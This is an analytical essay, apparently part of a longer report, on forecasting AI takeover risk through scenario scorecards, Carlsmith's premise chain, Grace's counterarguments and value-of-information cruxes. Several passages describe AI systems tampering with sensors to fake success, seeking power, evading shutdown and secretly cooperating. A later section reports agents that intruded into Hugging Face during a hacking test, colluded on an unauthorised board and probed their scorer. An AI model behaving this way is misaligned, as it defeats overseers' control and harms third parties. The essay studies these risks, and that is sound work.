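### Why the comparison is unequal

Researchers scored the surveys by the probabilities forecasters gave to outcomes. Most of a scenario's predictions have no probabilities, so its authors can only estimate how closely events have matched it. If an outcome happens, a scenario that included it appears right, although a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance may also have been well calibrated.

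Surveys and scenarios have covered the same quantity in only a few cases.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* and its model | Surveys | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% by the end of 2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Revenue of AI companies | OpenAI at $18 billion a year | About half the actual total for leading companies | OpenAI at about $20 billion a year |
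| METR's 80% time horizon | A typical matching run of the model was almost exactly on pace in early 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The scenario did better on revenue, and its model probably did better on time horizons, although the forecasts covered different periods. Both approaches' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. These results slightly favour the scenario, but three cases are far too few to rank the approaches.

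Selection makes the scenarios' record look better than it is. If 50 people publish confident stories about AI, a few will do well by luck. People remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because so much of it came true, and readers take *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier success. *2025 in AI predictions* lists bold predictions that failed. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

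*AI 2027* also combines argument with forecasting. Its introduction, reposted in climateerinvest's *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), credits trend extrapolation, expert feedback and war games, among other sources. According to the biographies that Kokotajlo and Lifland posted with the scenario, Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Simple trend extrapolation also did well in the tournament, so some of the scenario's accuracy may come from following trends rather than from its arguments about what would happen next.

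A scenario's early chapters are also the easiest to get right. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays about the path to superintelligence, lists AGI by 2027 as still open and explosive growth in AI's abilities from 2027 to 2029 as pending. Similarly, *AI 2027*'s self-assessment covers its chapters on programming tools and revenue, but not those in which AI systems gain power over people.

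### From capabilities to takeover

In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. If accurate forecasts of AI progress indicated good judgement about takeover, the most accurate participants should instead have tended towards similar estimates of long-run risk. Accuracy may still matter, because superforecasters and experts agreed on many of the short-run questions despite disagreeing about extinction, so the outcomes of those questions couldn't favour either side.

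Learning that AI is progressing faster than expected can still raise a risk estimate. In a survey from May and June 2026, LEAP panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A forecaster who accepts both figures, considers no other speeds and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate the risk at 3.6%. If the success of *AI 2027* convinces her that rapid progress has a 60% chance, her estimate rises to 6.8%.

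But she would still rely on the panel for the 2% and the 10%. A correct forecast of test scores doesn't show whether rapid progress makes catastrophe 10% likely or 60% likely. The panel's question also covers people who use AI to kill and leaves out a takeover with few deaths, so it doesn't quite measure the risk of takeover.

Researchers can't yet score predictions about AI systems' goals the way they score those about capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that the post could grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously but had no comparable measure of alignment, meaning whether a system has the goals its makers intended. Good behaviour isn't such a measure, because a system with other goals might also behave well. Even predictions about visible behaviour can be hard to grade. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025, deployed systems would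 no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement. In 2025, the chatbot Grok described itself as "MechaHitler", but the post leaves open whether this counted as a miss, because users had partly provoked it.

Takeover also depends on how people respond, and the scenarios have been less accurate about this. Chip controls came well before Kokotajlo predicted. *AI 2027* had the US Defense Department signing contracts with leading AI companies in late 2026, but the department signed $800 million worth in 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is also secure against major criminal hackers by mid-2026, but its authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level. Because some responses came earlier than predicted and others haven't happened, a forecaster can't correct for these errors by assuming governments and companies always move slowly.

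In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They had not said this clearly before, and some of them had made this assumption even though their published notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. The dates therefore don't account for the chance that governments or companies hold AI back, which a forecaster of takeover has to estimate.

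People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what will happen once AI is very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will adopt it slowly wherever mistakes are costly, which would leave time to find and fix problems. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. It expects AI companies to be the boldest, because little prevents a company from using its newest system in its own research.

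## What would change an estimate of AI takeover?

How far a good argument should move an estimate of takeover depends on which part of the calculation it changes. This is easy to work out with Carlsmith's chain of premises, the first five of which imply a 5.4% chance of takeover by 2070.

### Where an argument enters the calculation

An argument against one premise lowers the total in proportion, and refuting any premise reduces it to zero. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy. If a critic persuades him to lower his credence in it from 40% to 20%, the total also halves, from 5.4% to 2.7%. An argument for a premise can raise the total only as far as certainty about that premise would. The second premise already has 80%, so certainty about it would raise the total only to 6.8%, while certainty about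 the third would raise it to 13.5%.

That changes if someone finds a route to takeover outside the chain, such as a quiet takeover that never causes a trillion dollars of damage. If the chain has probability p and the new route has an independent probability q, the total is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 5.4% and q at 5%, the total is 10.1%. Halving the probability of the third premise now lowers the total only to 7.6%, provided that the new route doesn't rely on that premise. The new route probably does rely on it, at least partly. Every route to takeover requires AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend, so an argument that such goals will be rare should lower both p and q.

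An argument can also show that two premises are correlated. Suppose AI systems have a 50% chance of being good at hiding their goals. If they are, the third and fifth premises are each 70% likely, and if they aren't, each is 10% likely. Each premise still averages 40%, as in Carlsmith's chain, but both hold 25% of the time (the average of 49% and 1%), rather than the 16% that comes from multiplying 40% by 40%. This raises the total from 5.4% to about 8.5%. Carlsmith's credence in the fifth premise is meant to assume that the third holds, so this argument should change his estimate only if he overlooked the correlation. Someone who had estimated the two premises separately would need to raise the fifth from 40% to 62.5%.

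Other arguments barely affect the total today but imply a prediction that people can check soon. Suppose a forecaster at 5.4% thinks a test result has a 60% chance of appearing if takeover is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should raise her forecast to 14.6% if the result appears and lower it to 2.8% if it doesn't. Writing these numbers down beforehand makes it harder for her to explain the result away.

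### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts divides the usual case for catastrophe into three claims: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be very bad for people, and the systems will be capable enough to achieve them. Most of her counterarguments lower the probability of one of these claims. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts all three as likely, but acknowledges that changing one's mind about any of them would change the overall estimate.

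Grace also describes what the world would look like if each counterargument were right, which makes many of them testable. For example, she thinks useful AI systems may resemble bundles of habits more than single-minded planners. If so, companies should find it easy to build systems that have no goals of their own, and training should never unexpectedly produce a goal-seeking system.

One of Grace's counterarguments concerns how closely an AI system's values must match ours. Some writers on AI risk had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. For example, an AI system that didn't understand boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face, which looks badly wrong without a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, much as a person listing human values from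 memory might forget boredom. But image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learns values from many examples may likewise end up only slightly off. People's values also differ, so some difference must be tolerable. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values, since its real ones could be almost anything.

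Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that an AI system whose values were slightly off in every situation would do little harm. They instead expect values that are nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few unusual ones. For example, if people judge a system's work through cameras and other sensors, and the system tampers with them, a failure can look exactly like a success, and people will reward it. More training examples won't correct this, because people would label the fake successes as good too. They also point out that image generators imitate existing faces, whereas people want AI to do things nobody has done before. When researchers instead search for the image that a face detector rates most highly, the result often isn't a face.

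The two sides predict much the same behaviour in ordinary use. Grace expects trained systems to behave as though they share our values. Jenner and Treutlein expect the same, except where a system can look good without being good. Years of good behaviour from chatbots would therefore be weak evidence for either side. More informative tests would let a system earn a high score without doing the work, and let people find out afterwards what it did.

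Grace's argument about power bears on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems' power-seeking would grow until they disempower humanity. Grace thinks the usual comparison with humans' dominance over other animals overstates the importance of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge and tools that other people built up, and from being able to trade with them. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years.

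An AI system somewhat smarter than any human might likewise contribute more than the best scientists while remaining far less capable than society as a whole. To gain power it would need money, legal rights and trust, all of which people could withhold. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. If she is right, we should see AI systems do impressive research that their owners sell to everyone, but we should not see the systems build up private fortunes or secret technology.

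Jenner and Treutlein respond that companies will keep building more capable systems, well past those slightly smarter than humans, until some could overpower humanity. They argue that people want some very difficult things, such as an end to all disease, and that competition makes other goals harder, such as winning an election when the other party also has a powerful AI system.

A commenter on their reply objected that the ability needed for a takeover rises too, because people gain better tools and experience. A few modern soldiers could defeat a large ancient army, but no soldier can conquer a modern country alone, since others have the same weapons. The commenter thought the main question was whether AI systems would secretly cooperate. One of the reply's authors agreed that it hadn't dealt with this well, and added that people might also lose control gradually while still legally owning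 everything.

How much Grace's argument should lower an estimate depends on the estimate's deadline. If it persuades a forecaster to halve the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, the estimate for 2070 falls from 5.4% to 2.7%. The reply that companies will eventually build stronger systems should raise it again only if the forecaster expects them to do so by 2070. Grace concluded that risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her essay therefore gives someone whose estimate is 90% more reason to change it than someone whose estimate is 5%.

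### Value of information

Forecasters can also compare questions by how much they expect to learn from the answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues selected the most promising and ranked them by value of information, the average amount by which learning the answer would change a person's belief.

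Let U be the claim in dispute and C a possible event. The value of information is

P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

where D measures the distance between a new probability a and an old one b:

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

This equals the expected improvement in the forecaster's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The researchers preferred logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

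In one example, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, these are distances of about 0.0080 and 0.0027 from her original forecast. Their average, weighted by 35% and 65%, is the question's value, 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so this question provides about 2% of the maximum. Even the concerned group's best questions have a median value close to this.

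An alarming event can have little value of information if it is very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They matter to people who monitor AI, even though a forecaster doesn't expect to learn much by waiting for them.

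### The strongest cruxes

The table shows the median probability each group gave to some of the most informative events, followed by the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a lasting collapse, so these figures don't measure takeover directly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes / if no |
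|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
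| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate median, and the researchers calculated the "if no" figures from participants' other answers, so a row's numbers don't necessarily describe any one person.

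Apart from the opinions of people they trusted, the sceptics would learn most from events that showed AI doing harm or technology becoming deadlier. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers could make AI safe. If experts they chose agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

Several widely discussed events had no value of information for the median person in either group. These included 4% annual growth in the US economy, a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, and the publication of several peer-reviewed examples of AI systems seeking resources or self-preservation. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce and so would reveal little. A mathematical breakthrough would also barely change the sceptics' estimates. They gave AI a 20%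 chance of solving one of several famous open problems by 2030, and their median estimate would be 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. Forecasters may therefore see faster progress than they expected without changing their views of catastrophe.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The question about replication and shutdown was the one most likely to bring the two groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants who start 22.7 percentage points apart, a sceptic at 0.2% whom they call Blake and a concerned participant at 22.9% whom they call Yael.

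Blake gives the finding a 15% chance, and would put the risk at 0.22% if it happens and just under 0.2% if it doesn't. Yael gives it a 31.5% chance, and would put the risk at 30.5% if it happens and 19.4% if it doesn't. The gap between them would therefore widen to about 30.3 points if an evaluator found these abilities, and narrow to about 19.2 if none did. The researchers combined the two people's forecasts into a 22.2% chance of the finding and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, down 1.22 from the original 22.7. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point. The published figure appears to come from taking the 5.35% reduction the study calculated on a logarithmic scale and applying it to the original gap in points.

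With either calculation, the effect is small because Blake and Yael disagree more about what the finding would mean than about whether it will happen. The finding would barely change Blake's estimate, whereas it would close nearly the whole gap if both thought it made catastrophe 90% likely. The median sceptic's estimate would rise more, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic considers the finding very unlikely. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned people becoming a little less worried if it hasn't happened by 2030.

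Even the concerned participants interpreted the finding differently. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be somewhat reassured that evaluators had noticed the abilities in time. How an evaluator discovered the abilities would probably matter as much as the discovery itself.

The participants may also have missed better questions, and several weak cruxes may be informative together. The study didn't cover how people would react to combinations of events. Five independent surprises that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 32, although surprises about AI are seldom independent.

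### Questions from expert interviews

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for better questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for plausible events that would significantly change it. The answers became 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, most of whom doubted that AI would cause extinction, estimated how likely each event was and how their own probability of extinction would change if it happened.

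The table lists the five most informative questions for these superforecasters and the best one from a comparison set of popular questions on two forecasting websites. Each score is a percentage of what an oracle's answer would be worth.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
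| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best website question: success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones on the websites. This difference may be due more to the websites than to the interviews, because questions become popular for many reasons and the sites don't try to find cruxes. Questions about concrete harm made up 20% of the interview set but only 7% of the questions on the sites.

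The question about people losing access to money and votes may be more useful for forecasting takeover than its score suggests. The answer would be yes, for example, if AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. That is closer to a loss of control than to extinction, the outcome the superforecasters were considering. Small samples are a problem here too, since eight people produced all the scores. McCaslin and colleagues also couldn't tell whether experts and superforecasters preferred different questions because of their training or because the experts were already more worried.

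### Has the replication crux been met?

The question resolves as yes only if METR (formerly ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator concludes by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating without human help, acquire the resources they need, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real conditions or from tests that closely simulate them.

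The UK government's AI Security Institute tested parts of this in 2025. Its researchers found that models could complete many of the separate tasks involved in replication, but concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. This doesn't meet the criteria, but it suggests that the sceptics' 1% was too low.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings concern unauthorised intrusion and cooperation, and don't establish that the agents could copy themselves to new machines and survive an attempt to shut them down, so they don't meet the criteria either.

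The intrusion is still relevant to both disputes over Grace's essay. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which resembles the concern that AI systems will pursue a good score instead of the intended result. The agents' cooperation also bears on whether AI systems would work together without permission. But an evaluation of hacking encourages systems to look for weaknesses, and trying to understand a scorer is different from trying to control humanity's future. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly, so human carelessness is partly to blame in such cases.

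Another crux may be closer to resolving. It resolves yes if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, which in the study includes autonomous hacking. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after the intrusion, but a judge would have to decide whether that counts as disabling the system. If it does, the sceptics' forecasts imply only a small change in their median estimate, to 0.2%.

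Those forecasts record how people in 2023 expected to react. No participant or panel appears to have published an updated forecast in response to the intrusion, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimates of AI catastrophe date from May and June, before it happened. A real incident may also affect people differently from the one they imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a sceptic imagining an AI system that resists shutdown may picture a harmless technicality, while a worried participant pictures a system that defies governments.

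### Updates you can see coming

A forecaster who expects future incidents to make her more worried should ask why she isn't more worried already. Her credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

This follows because C either happens or doesn't. The forecaster with the test had a 22.2% chance of moving to 14.6% and a 77.8% chance of moving to 2.8%, and the weighted average is the 5.4% she started with.

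If she broke the rule, she would accept bets that she expects to regret. Suppose her credence is 5%, but she expects it to average 10% next year. She would now sell for $5 a ticket that pays $100 if takeover happens, even though she expects to value it at $10 a year later. She could avoid that loss by raising her credence to 10% today.

A forecaster can consistently think her estimate will probably fall, as long as the probability-weighted average of her possible future estimates equals her current one. If she is at 5%, she might have a 90% chance of falling to 3% and a 10% chance of jumping to 23%. Years without an alarming incident would slowly lower her estimate, while a single incident could raise it sharply. If someone predicts that they will "probably update upwards", we can't call them inconsistent without knowing how far their estimate would fall otherwise.

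One sceptic in the 2023 study applied this reasoning to their own forecast. They had given catastrophe a 0.000001% chance, then estimated a roughly 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that the forecast might be too low and raised it tenfold. The right increase depends on the size of the expected change. If the forecast had a 50% chance of rising to 0.0001% and would otherwise stay the same, it should already have been about 0.00005%, fifty times the original.

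Carlsmith made the same point in a 2023 essay on predictable updating, arguing that people who expect to worry much more once they see advanced AI up close should worry accordingly now. This is good advice if the future worry would be a reasonable response to evidence. If a forecaster expects to overreact to a frightening demonstration, or to copy everyone around her, she should try to correct that reaction when it comes instead of adopting it early.

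The rule also limits how much an expected incident should change an estimate. Suppose that before July 2026 a forecaster put the chance of takeover at 5.4% and the chance of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face at 80%. If she thought takeover had a 2.2% chance without such an intrusion, she must have given it a 6.2% chance with one. Moving from 5.4% to 6.2% after the intrusion would be consistent with her earlier beliefs. To justify moving to 20%, she would need to identify something about the incident that she hadn't expected, such as the number of agents that joined in.
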